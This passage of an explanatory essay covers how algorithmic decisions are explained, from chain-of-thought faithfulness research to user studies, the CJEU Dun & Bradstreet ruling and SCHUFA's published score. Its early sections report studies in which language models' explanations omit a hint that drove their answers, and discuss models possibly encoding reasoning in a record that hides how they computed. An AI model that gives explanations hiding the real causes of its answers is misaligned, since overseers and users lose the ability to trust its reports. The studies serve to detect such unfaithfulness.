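Only the text carries information from one round to the next. Models keep some internal values to save time, but they could recompute these from the text. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. That person would write down results to use later, but not all the mental arithmetic behind them, and might use private abbreviations.

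Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which come up in many counting problems and begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, the program multiplies the first number by the last, the second by the second-last and so on, then adds the products:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

The program writes down one number per round, and it needs all the earlier numbers to compute 42. But the record leaves out the multiplications, so a reader who sees only 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 cannot be sure how the program got from one number to the next.

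A second program could leave the same record by a different procedure, multiplying the *n*th number by (4*n* − 2)/(*n* + 1) to get the next one. Its multipliers would be 1, 2, 2.5, 2.8 and 3. A third program could work out two numbers per round and write down only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. (Levy and colleagues give the shorter record as 1, 2, 5, apparently by mistake.) A fourth could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract it again when reading. Its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which looks wrong to anyone who doesn't know the code, but the program would still report 42.

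These examples prove that a computation can depend on a record that doesn't show how the computation works, but not that language models often write in code. Levy and colleagues accept that training on ordinary language may make models more likely to use words with their ordinary meanings.

### Changing a written step

Researchers can test how a process uses its record by changing the record. Suppose they change the 5 to a 6 just after the program writes 14. The program that adds products now gets 44, while the one that only multiplies the latest number still gets 42.

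Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran a similar test inside language models in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, using chains of facts about made-up names. For example, a prompt might state that Blick's owner is Dorn, Dorn's neighbour is Velp and Tarn's neighbour is Mosk, then ask for the neighbour of Blick's owner. The model writes "Dorn" as its first step and answers "Velp". The researchers also run a version in which Blick's owner is Tarn. They then return to the original run and replace the model's internal activity at the written step "Dorn" with its activity at the written step "Tarn" from the second run. If the model uses its written step, it should now answer "Mosk".

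Qwen3-4B, a small model, gave the predicted new answer in 76.9% of cases when the activity was put at the written step, but in only 11.3% when the same activity was put at a random position. Altering the underlying fact in the prompt by the same method produced the predicted answer in 83% of cases, so the written step had nearly as much influence as the fact itself.

Editing the written word instead produced the predicted answer more often, in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing makes models seem to rely on their written steps more than they do. But their internal test may underestimate this reliance because it alters only one layer, and the model can still pick up the original word from earlier layers. By either measure, most of Qwen3-4B's steps mattered. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps much less as the chains grew longer. The internal test succeeded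 in 68.4% of cases for two steps and 29.7% for six.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model's answer often becomes fixed in a single step, well before the written reasoning ends, and that the later steps don't change it. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

All of this is consistent with Levy and colleagues, since the 14 is also necessary for the 42 in their example. A reader who sees "Dorn" learns which intermediate result the model went on to use, but not how the model looked it up.

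### Explanations given after the answer

When a model explains an answer afterwards, it produces the explanation in a new computation. That computation might draw on whatever caused the answer, or it might construct a plausible story from the question and the answer alone. To tell the two apart, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes in *What Would Falsify It?* that researchers should compare any positive result with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the cause in question.

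The experiments added a claim to multiple-choice questions that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often when the claim was included. Yet two of the models attributed their answer to the expert in fewer than 2% of their explanations, and the third in 6.4%.

The explanations therefore left out a major cause of the answers. But the expert's opinion could still have influenced the computation that produced an explanation without appearing in the text, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models in three ways.

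The first method ranked a model's internal components by how much of the effect they carried. In early work on how a different hint affected the answer, using 35 questions, 24 of 476 components accounted for 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind. On the explanation, the same method failed both of its checks, each of which required a factor of 2. The effect was 0.57 times its own spread, and the top components did 1.85 times as well as random ones.

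The second was to copy internal activity from the answer into the explanation. This changed the model's predictions for the explanation's next word by 0.194 on the scale Eftekharizadeh used. Copying activity from a run in which the expert had named another option changed them by almost as much, 0.189, so the first result may not be evidence that the computations behind the answer and the explanation share a cause.

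The third approach was to find a pattern of internal activity that revealed which option the expert had named, then remove it. In Llama-3.2-3B, this had a small but measurable effect on the explanation, but removing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels had 61% to 76% as much effect.

A fourth model passed one version of the third test, but the edit in that version was roughly three times as large as in one control and twelve times as large as in the other, which could account for the result. Eftekharizadeh stresses that a failed check means "not established". The explanation may still depend on the real cause in a way these methods missed.

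### Training models to explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain its own computations, using the results of experiments on it as training data. In one task, Qwen3-8B saw a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Its predictions were completely right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% afterwards. In another task, it had to predict what would happen to its output if researchers replaced a particular piece of its internal activity. Its score on this task rose from 5.0% to 64.0%.

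Training therefore improved models' reports about which inputs mattered and their predictions of what an internal change would do. Such a prediction concerns the inside of the model, but it covers a single experiment, not the steps behind an answer. Li and colleagues could check each prediction against the experiment they had run, but nobody has a verified record of all the steps in a large model against which to check a full explanation.

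Strictly speaking, the trained copy of Qwen was describing the original, not itself. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its old behaviour, with a penalty for drifting from that behaviour, but it drifted a little anyway. Where old and new behaviour differed on questions with hints, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. Internal changes that affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89). Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. Each model was trained and tested on one narrow kind of question, so the result may not extend to explanations in general.

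Researchers disagree about whether models have *privileged access*, meaning information about their own workings that an outside observer lacks. Two studies offer evidence that they do. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, scored only 58.1% on hints and 54.1% on internal changes. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were slightly more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

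By contrast, Zeng and colleagues improved models' predictions about themselves by rewarding correct ones, but found no consistent advantage for a model predicting its own behaviour. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Barez and colleagues cite a study of sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Models in that study predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

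### Using a self-report

An auditor can use a self-report without settling that dispute. If the model reports that a higher rent would have raised the award, the auditor can start by testing the rent. Zeng and colleagues found in preliminary trials that self-reports can suggest useful hypotheses, though the benefits were small and depended on the setting.

A report of steps can also serve as an argument for the answer. If the claimant has Rule A and the model writes 500 − 360 = 140, she can check that 140 is the correct award however the model arrived at it, but she cannot conclude that the model followed Rule A or that it will get next month's award right. For high-stakes decisions, Li and colleagues recommend checking self-reports against experiments on the model. These experiments require permission to run the model on other inputs or to examine its internal activity.

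## Experiments on what people understand from each kind of explanation

An experimenter has to give the claimant a task to find out whether an explanation helps her, and different tasks test different kinds of knowledge.

### What the tests measure

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two common tests. In *forward simulation*, a person sees the inputs, sometimes with an explanation, and predicts the system's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, she changes an input so that the output changes too. Some experimenters also ask people to describe how the system works, and many ask them to rate their own understanding. If the office uses Rule A, the questions for the claimant might be these:

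| Question | Right answer | What a right answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts did the office use? | Earnings and rent | She knows the inputs |
| What would you get if you earned 950? | 110 | She knows the function near her own case |
| What earnings would give you 200? | 800 | She can also reason from output to input |
| What does the office do with your earnings first? | It subtracts 300 | She knows a step of the procedure |
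| How well do you understand your award? | None | Only how well she thinks she understands it |

Predictions test only knowledge of the process's function. Someone who wrongly believed that the office used Rule B would answer both prediction questions correctly, but a question about a rent of 600 would expose the mistake. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) examines how the choice of questions affects the results by varying the follow-up questions for a fixed set of explanations.

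People can also predict an output correctly without learning anything from the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore compares predictions with and without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did. Even this comparison does not work well for photographs because, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conversational Explanations*, anyone can recognise the object in a picture and so predict what a good classifier will call it. They instead showed people heatmaps from three classifiers that had given identical answers, and asked which classifier would do best on new pictures. They chose pictures for which the better classifiers had more sensible heatmaps, so the task tests whether people can read a heatmap rather than whether they know how the classifier works.

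### Three earlier studies

In *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with automatically generated explanations, then tested the participants. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did improved understanding and trust. Explanations of why it had not acted differently led to less understanding. Programmers in the Whyline studies often wanted to know why something hadn't happened, so people may not learn the most from answers to the questions they ask most often.

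In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied explanations of a music recommender. The program searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes best matched the participant's, and picked 20 artists they often played. A set of 100 decision trees then chose songs by those artists, using features such as loudness and tempo.

The study varied how *sound* the explanations were, meaning how accurately they described the program, and how *complete* they were, meaning how much of the program they covered. The soundest version showed a sample of the actual trees, while the least sound replaced them with one tree that used a single feature. The most complete versions included all 15 listeners and a flow chart of the whole process.

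Seventeen people took part, none with a background in computer science, and each version had only four or five readers. Kulesza and colleagues scored their understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct and incorrect statements. The best score was 8.4, and three of the top four scores went to people whose explanations were both sound and complete. Only people in that group correctly described how the program chose songs. Those who saw the actual trees but no flow chart had some of the lowest scores.

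All 17 people had a full list of the features that the program could use, yet each of them at some point assumed it had other information, such as the tone of the singer's voice. They talked much more about features than about the process, and one concluded that a song was selected only for its loudness. Few people consulted the flow chart, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other part of the explanation. The study is too small to measure how much a flow chart helps, but it shows that people can have a complete list of inputs and still be wrong about both the inputs and the process.

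*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 199 people and an algorithm for graduate school admissions. The algorithm multiplied each of an applicant's attributes by a weight, added up the results, and used the total to choose one of four decisions, from strong reject to strong accept. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. The other four groups saw either fixed example applicants or an applicant whose details they could change, with or without a chart of how the weighted attributes added up.

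The quiz had 12 questions, including predictions for new applicants and questions about which change would help an applicant most. Most people would guess that better grades help, so Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes and asked what would happen if their values rose.

| What people saw | Quiz score (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
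| Fixed examples, no chart | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples, with chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable applicant, no chart | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable applicant, with chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

The chart raised scores by 0.8 of a question with fixed examples and by 0.6 with an adjustable applicant. Cheng and colleagues report a larger gain, about one question, but they seem to have counted the control group among the people who saw examples without a chart. Letting people change the applicant's details raised scores by more than 1.5 questions, with or without the chart, though it took them longer. So people learned more about the function by trying out inputs than by looking at the weights. Fixed examples without a chart did not lead to significantly higher scores than the bare list, although Cheng and colleagues describe them as an improvement in the text.

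The algorithm behind these results only multiplies and adds, but people who could see its workings and try any input still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

### Complex algorithms that people can predict

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that people can predict an algorithm, however complex its computation, if it meets three conditions:

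- It is *available* if the concept behind it comes readily to mind. Ranking posts by likes is available, but ranking them by their share of commas is not.
- It is *compact* if people can hold it in mind as one concept. A ranking by likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views, is not compact.
- It is *aligned* if people and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. A ranking by likes is no longer aligned if the researchers add random noise to the counts.

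The theory predicts that people will fail if even one condition is missing. To test it, the researchers assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X, about 50 people to each. Participants saw some posts that their algorithm ranked high and some that it ranked low, but no description of the algorithm. They practised predicting which of two new posts it would rank higher, learning after each attempt whether they were right, and then took a final test without feedback.

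People made correct predictions 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm that met all three and at most 61.6% for any other. Meeting only one or two conditions made no detectable difference.

The complexity of the computation had little effect on whether people could predict an algorithm's output. One of the predictable algorithms used a deep learning model to find the most toxic posts, while almost no one could predict the output of an algorithm that simply counted commas. A person can therefore learn much of what a neural network does without knowing its weights.

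The researchers also asked participants how they thought the algorithm worked. Those who described it correctly got 97.5% of their predictions right, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a fully or largely correct description, and 125 of those 133 had algorithms that met all three conditions. People who did not know the rule usually relied on familiar features. Among those whose algorithm did not use likes, views or similar counts, 44% believed that it did.

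Some people predicted well with the wrong rule. One ranked shorter posts higher and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm used likes, retweets and views. In the pairs that the researchers compared, ranking by replies, retweets or views always gave the same order as ranking by likes. Predictions about those pairs therefore could not show that someone was using the wrong measure, just as awards alone could not distinguish Rule A from Rule B in the range where the two rules agree.

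Part of the theory is true almost by definition, because someone who has found the right concept and applies it as the algorithm does must predict correctly. The experiment adds evidence that people can find such a concept from examples in a few minutes, and that they rarely do so when a condition is missing. The researchers decided for themselves which algorithms met each condition and chose clear cases. Few of the algorithms were ones that platforms use, and none was personalised.

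The study does not measure what an explanation would add, because nobody received one, but it suggests that explanations might help most with rules that people would not guess but could easily apply once told. The comma ranking is one example, and Rule A, which no claimant would think of by herself, is another. One sentence about the process might do more good for such a rule than any number of examples. A sentence would help less with a rule that people cannot hold in mind, and no explanation would let them predict random noise.

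### Feature scores, rules and counterfactuals

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared different styles of explanation by having 288 people decide whether to approve loans. One group worked alone. Another saw an AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw all of this plus one kind of explanation:

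| Style | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Feature-based | A SHAP score for how much each attribute counted for or against the recommendation |
| Rule-based | An if-then rule that predicts the AI's recommendation with high probability |
| Counterfactual | Three altered applications that would have changed the recommendation |
| Example-based | The three most similar applications in the training data, with the AI's predictions for them |

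Participants practised on eight applications, made decisions on eight more, and then rated how easy the explanation was to understand. Counterfactuals received lower ratings than feature-based explanations, and no other pair of styles differed significantly.

Cau and Spano expected feature-based explanations to produce the most accurate decisions, but the difference did not meet the standard they had set in advance. In a later, exploratory analysis, people given counterfactual explanations made better decisions. Almost all of that gain seems to have come from the three of the eight applications where the AI's recommendation was wrong. The effect would be valuable if it held up in a study designed to test for it.

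The experiment counted a decision as correct if it matched the right answer in the loan data, so a participant could do well by judging the applicants sensibly and ignoring the AI. It therefore did not test whether people understood the AI. The AI made its recommendations by combining the outputs of 100 decision trees, but none of the explanations described that process. The if-then rules came from separate software that had searched for a pattern in the AI's recommendations.

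Some participants who had learned which inputs mattered also wanted to know the process or its rationale. Ten people who saw feature scores wanted to know more about why the attributes had the weights they did, and twelve who saw rules complained of a lack of reasoning behind them. One person found the counterfactuals helpful but hard to trust because of "not knowing the mechanisms behind the AI". Consumers ask for similar information when they complain about credit scores.

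*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured how well people understood a model with point counterfactuals, with interval counterfactuals, and with no explanation. A *point* counterfactual gives a single alternative value, while an *interval* counterfactual gives a range. Only interval counterfactuals significantly improved people's understanding. If the office uses Rule C, a point counterfactual might be that the claimant would get nothing if she earned 1,000, and an interval counterfactual that she would get nothing if she earned 1,000 or more. The interval gives her the function's result for many more inputs in about the same number of words, which may be why intervals worked better.

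### When people feel that they understand

People's ratings of their own understanding often disagree with their test results, in both directions. In the admissions experiment, the chart of the workings raised quiz scores but not ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made the algorithm look complicated, so people underestimated how much they had learned. According to *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, people consistently report that point counterfactuals help them understand a model, but several studies from 2021 and 2022 could not confirm this with objective tests.

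In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one group of only five people used heatmaps from LIME. Before a 15-minute reading session, they picked the best of the three classifiers 36% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, and rated their understanding at 4.6 out of 7. After the session, they picked the best classifier 32% of the time and rated their understanding at 4.4.

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they understood the algorithm, while Cau and Spano asked whether the explanation was easy to understand. The claimant could truthfully call her letter easy to understand without knowing how the office got 140. So the low ratings for counterfactuals in the loan study don't show that people learned less from them, since three altered applications may just take more effort to read than a bar chart.

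Ratings are still useful for some purposes. Someone who finds an explanation confusing may stop reading it, and someone who wrongly thinks she understands a decision may not appeal. But to find out whether people can work out their awards from its letters, an office has to ask people to calculate an award.

### Laboratory tasks and real disputes

The admissions and loan experiments used strangers' applications, took about 20 minutes and paid participants a few dollars or pounds. Kulesza and colleagues' participants received recommendations based on their own favourite artists, but a bad song does little harm. A claimant who depends on her award has much more reason to study an explanation, and she knows her own circumstances better than any participant knew an applicant's. But she may have only one letter to learn from, while participants in the feed experiment saw many examples and learned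 whether each practice answer was right.

Her task is also different, because to contest a decision she has to show that a fact is wrong, that the office misapplied its rule, or that the rule itself is unlawful or unfair. Prediction tests do not measure whether she can do this. Suppose the office's program wrongly takes the 60% before the allowance. She gets full marks for predicting an award of 230 at earnings of 950, but the correct award is 110, and she may not know that anything is wrong.

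Popowski and colleagues accept that people often need to know an algorithm's internal workings to find errors, but their experiment did not test whether people could find them. The Whyline studies measured how well people found faults, but the participants were programmers. None of the experiments on feeds, admissions or loans gave people a wrong decision about themselves and asked them to find the mistake. A closer test would plant errors in both the facts and the process, then compare people who received only a list of inputs with people who also received the rule or a trace.

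People who dispute an algorithm's decision may want other things more than an understanding of the algorithm. None of the explanations in the admissions experiment changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Some participants objected to a machine making the decision at all, and one wanted an interview so that she could "sell my case to the admissions officer directly".

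## Court cases and a published credit score

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness, yet the score it later sent her showed very good credit standing. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which identifies the customer only as CK.

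The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". As an invented example, suppose it rated her 40 for her age, 20 for her address and 90 for her job, and averaged these to get 50. CK knows her age, address and job, but even if she also knows that all three count equally, she can't work out the 50 because she doesn't know that the company turns an age of 34 into a rating of 40.

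### What the court's expert asked for

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. It lost in October 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused. The city considered the company's obligation met, although the company had sent CK nothing more since the decision. She went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine the minimum the company had to provide.

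| The expert's list | What it covers |
|---|---|
| The personal data that the company used, such as date of birth, address and sex | Input facts |
| The mathematical formula behind the score | Process |
| The value that CK received for each factor | Intermediate values, as in a trace |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | The rest of the process |

The intervals are easy to overlook. In the invented example, the rating of 40 might apply to everyone aged 30 to 34, in which case CK's score would change on her next birthday. She could check this year's score with the formula and her values, but she would need the intervals to predict next year's.

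The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. Many formulas would fit her score alone, just as three rules fitted the benefit claimant's award of 140, so she could not have told whether the company had used the formula it gave her. Other people's scores would provide a much better test, but listing them would expose those people's data.

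### The procedure and principles actually applied

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what this information must include. On 27 February 2025 the Court answered that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. In comparing translations of the regulation, the Court noted that the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic".

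Under this ruling, a company cannot meet its obligation just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because the Court considered neither concise and intelligible enough. A company also cannot refuse to explain a calculation on the grounds that it is complex. An explanation may still include a formula, and one as short as Rule A might well be intelligible by itself, though a printout of a neural network's weights would not be.

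The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Such an explanation describes the function only for data close to hers, so it is an odd way to satisfy a right to learn the procedure. The Court wrote that the national court "could" find such information sufficient for profiling like CK's, so judges remain free to ask for more.

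One passage of the judgment requires only that a person can understand which of her data the company used. Read alone, that passage could be satisfied by a list of inputs. The press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release has no legal force, but its wording fits the rest of the judgment better.

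The GDPR entitles people to see the personal data that a company holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. These rights address wrong inputs and are separate from European law's remedy for an unexplained process.

The ruling is less clear about the third component, the rationale, than about the inputs and the process. The Court cites official guidelines under which a company should find simple ways to explain "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on". The word "or" seems to let a company name its criteria without justifying them. CK might then learn that her address had counted against her without learning why an address should count.

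The Court also said that CK was entitled to see the profile the company had supplied to the operator, if the company had not already sent it to her. If that profile differed from the good score the company had shown her, the company had to explain the difference. The words "actually applied" are important here because a true and clear account of how the company arrived at the good score would not have explained the refusal, since the operator did not act on that score.

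The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to check for herself that the explanation is true. The Court of Justice did not grant her the expert's list of other people's scores, but ruled that a company which claims trade secrets, or wants to protect other people's data, must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. A judge may therefore be able to run the expert's test even if CK cannot. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at risk, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. The Court interprets EU law and does not settle individual disputes, so it left CK's case to the judges in Vienna.

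### Disputes over public benefits

In the United States, people have challenged benefit calculations under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which entitles them to adequate notice and a fair chance to object. *K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho who received care through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The state set each person's budget using a formula that it at first refused to disclose, calling it a trade secret. Its letters told people that their budgets had gone down but did not explain why. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked the cuts, and in 2016 the trial court ruled that the state's method of setting budgets violated due process.

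The formula was unreliable as well as secret. The state had built it from records of earlier cases, after discarding a large share of them because they were incomplete or contained errors. A participant in the programme could have confirmed every fact in her own assessment without discovering these problems with the formula.

Arkansas once relied on nurses to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. It then adopted a computer program that sorted people into groups and set hours by group, and some people with severe disabilities lost many hours of care. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against using the method on the people who had sued. They argued that the state had adopted the method without proper public notice. Even a perfect explanation of one person's hours would not have answered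 that objection. Public consultation lets people question the rationale for a process before anyone applies it to them.

French law divides the explanation of an administrative decision into parts. Under article R. 311-3-1-2 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, a person affected by a decision based on an algorithm can ask for:

- the extent to which the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way;
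- the data it processed, and their sources;
- its parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to her situation;
- the operations it carried out.

If the benefits office were in France, it would have to give the claimant her earnings of 900 and rent of 500 with their sources, the 300 and the 60%, and the arithmetic that leads to 140. She could then redo the calculation and find out whether a mistake was in a fact, a number or a step. The office would not have to explain why 60% was chosen. The French rule also exempts secrets protected by law and covers only public bodies, so a similar rule in Austria would not have helped CK against a private company.

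### A credit score anyone can add up

Germany's best-known credit bureau, SCHUFA, is also a private company. It holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), a guide from the consumer finance website Biallo. Around 11,000 companies, including banks, shops and phone companies, can ask it how likely a customer is to pay. Schaaf (2026) writes in *Schufa* that its method of calculating scores used to be a closely guarded trade secret. In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score and published the whole formula. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks.

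The formula awards points for twelve criteria and adds them up. The table shows the maximum for each, as listed by Jäger, and the points for an invented woman who has rented the same flat for 25 years. She has always paid her bills and has never taken out a loan or a mortgage. She gets the maximum on everything else.

| Criterion | Maximum | Condition for the maximum | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
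| Payment defaults | 264 | None | 264 |
| Oldest bank contract | 69 | At least 20 years old | 69 |
| Oldest credit card | 81 | At least 15 years old | 81 |
| Current address | 94 | At least 20 years there | 94 |
| Newest credit line | 36 | None, or over two years old | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and cards in the past year | 117 | None | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past year | 99 | One at most | 99 |
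| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | 66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | No loan, or three years at most | 61 |
| Credit status | 19 | An instalment loan fully repaid | 9 |
| Mortgage | 55 | A current mortgage, or a guarantee for one | 0 |
| Identity check | 38 | Completed | 38 |
| **Total** | **999** | | **934** |

SCHUFA's pages on payment defaults, bank contracts, credit cards, addresses, account inquiries, other inquiries, credit status and mortgages give the same maximum points, which add up to 798. Jäger's figures for the other four criteria add up to 201, bringing the total to the maximum score of 999. The points also fit the lowest possible score, which is 100. Someone who has just settled a payment default gets 100 points for that criterion and would score 100 overall if she got none for the other eleven.

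The woman loses 65 points for never having borrowed. She gets no points for a mortgage, and 9 instead of 19 for credit status because she has never repaid an instalment loan.

If she moves to another rented flat, she loses all 94 points for her address and drops to 840. According to SCHUFA, an address earns no points for the first seven months and then 6 until 30 days after the first anniversary. The points rise yearly to 63 in the tenth year, then to 75 after 15 years and 94 after 20, so staying in the new flat would bring her back to 934 only after 20 years. If she bought the new flat with a mortgage instead, she would gain 55 points and have 895, provided that nothing else changed.

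SCHUFA has published nearly everything on the Vienna expert's list of minimum information, including the intervals. The woman can get the remaining item, her own data, free of charge. SCHUFA says people can calculate the score themselves without statistical expertise, and the arithmetic is simple enough for that.

Because the score is a sum, each criterion has the same effect regardless of the others. After her move, the woman is 159 points short of the maximum, 94 because of her address, 55 because she has no mortgage and 10 because of her credit status. SCHUFA's table of points therefore determines the function, unlike the attribution scores for the bank's two managers. The one exception is an unpaid default, for which SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells the company that a default exists.

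Publication also lets outsiders check some of what SCHUFA says about its process. SCHUFA reports that it has halved the weight of inquiries, from 40% in its existing score for banks to about 20% in the new one. The two kinds of inquiry are worth up to 117 + 99 = 216 points, or 22% of 999, so the 20% figure is about right, but outsiders still can't check the 40% figure.

### What people still asked

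vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) examines complaints about the new score that reached Germany's consumer advice centres between March and May. The centres had written up cases that they found especially striking. As vzbv, their national federation, notes, such files cannot show how often a problem occurs among people who seek advice, let alone in the whole population. They are useful for finding out what sort of explanation people felt they lacked.

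Some people's ratings had fallen from excellent or very good to good, acceptable or sufficient, although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed. One complained that his rating rose under the old system and fell sharply under the new one a day later. If his data were the same on both days, the change in process must have caused the fall. PwC Legal warns that the two scales are not comparable, so an old score of 98.5% does not convert to 985 points. Some complainants knew this but still could not tell how their new rating had been produced.

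The new formula alone cannot fully explain such a fall. Seeing which facts used to count for more would require comparing it with the old formula, but SCHUFA had kept that secret. The old formula was also much longer. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, mentions about 100 criteria, and PwC Legal mentions about 250 data points.

The individual complaints differ in what was missing:

| Missing | Example from the files |
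|---|---|
| Input facts | A man disputed how long he had lived at his address, according to SCHUFA's records. He could not find out where the information came from, and a correction required an official certificate that he would have to pay for. |
| Process | A rating fell from excellent to acceptable, and the customer could not tell which factors were responsible or how to improve it. |
| Rationale | "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" |

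The man with the disputed address can use the published formula to work out how many points the error might take off his score, although the formula does not reveal the error itself. If SCHUFA treated a home of 20 years as a new one, he would lose 94 points.

Complaints about the process are more surprising, given that the points are public. Some people had asked SCHUFA about their own scores and received only general information about the method. A public table also does not show a person which row has changed in her case. She has to obtain her data and check it against the criteria, much as the benefit claimant has to apply Rule A to her own figures. A letter listing her points before and after a change would save her this work.

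Many of the objections in vzbv's analysis concern the rationale. One customer had more than €300,000 available and no debts, and felt harmed by his score of 695. SCHUFA may have calculated that score correctly, because the twelve criteria don't include savings or income. Others asked why switching to a cheaper bank account should lower the score, or why a credit card has to be 15 years old to earn the maximum points. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated ordinary features of being young as risks. A person who gets her first credit card at 18 can't earn the maximum 81 points for it until she is 33.

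SCHUFA's website gives reasons for some of these criteria, although it did not write them as replies to vzbv. It cites statistics showing that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to have trouble paying. For mortgages, it cites statistics and also explains that banks check these borrowers especially thoroughly and that people who get a mortgage usually have stable finances. SCHUFA says long-standing contracts count in a customer's favour because she has shown over a longer period that she can meet her obligations. Jäger reports SCHUFA's figure that two thirds of 18- to 25-year-olds have a good or excellent score.

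These reasons explain the direction of an effect but not its size. SCHUFA gives no default rates for people who have recently moved, so nobody can judge from its page whether an address should be worth 94 points or 40. The address criterion also rests only on a correlation. Recent movers may default more often as a group, but this woman may have moved to a cheaper flat and now be able to pay her bills more easily. Better statistics could show whether the criterion improves predictions, but not whether it is fair to mark someone down for moving to take a job.

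One customer asked SCHUFA to review his score because he disagreed with the rating. He says SCHUFA replied only that the score was correct and that it could not change it. SCHUFA may have applied its formula without error, but its reply does not address an objection to the formula. vzbv notes that SCHUFA says it is working on a solution after criticism of how it treats changes of contract.

Knowing the formula also affects what people do. SCHUFA advises consumers to choose financial products they can keep for a long time, and to take out one large loan rather than several small ones. Some complainants felt forced to plan their contracts around the score. A customer with the full 117 points for account inquiries can lose them all by making three separate applications in a year, though SCHUFA counts any made within 28 days of each other as one. Now that the formula is no longer secret, she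 can weigh those points against the bank charges she would save, though she may reasonably resent having to choose.

### Which score did the company use?

A person can calculate her new SCHUFA score exactly and still not know why a company turned her down, because the company may have used another score. Jäger reported in April that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners would use the new score at first, that half were expected to use it by the end of 2026, and that banks would not adopt it before 2028. The claim about banks seems too sweeping, because a Handelsblatt article reposted by BIIA, an industry association, reported before the launch that the first few banks were already using the score.

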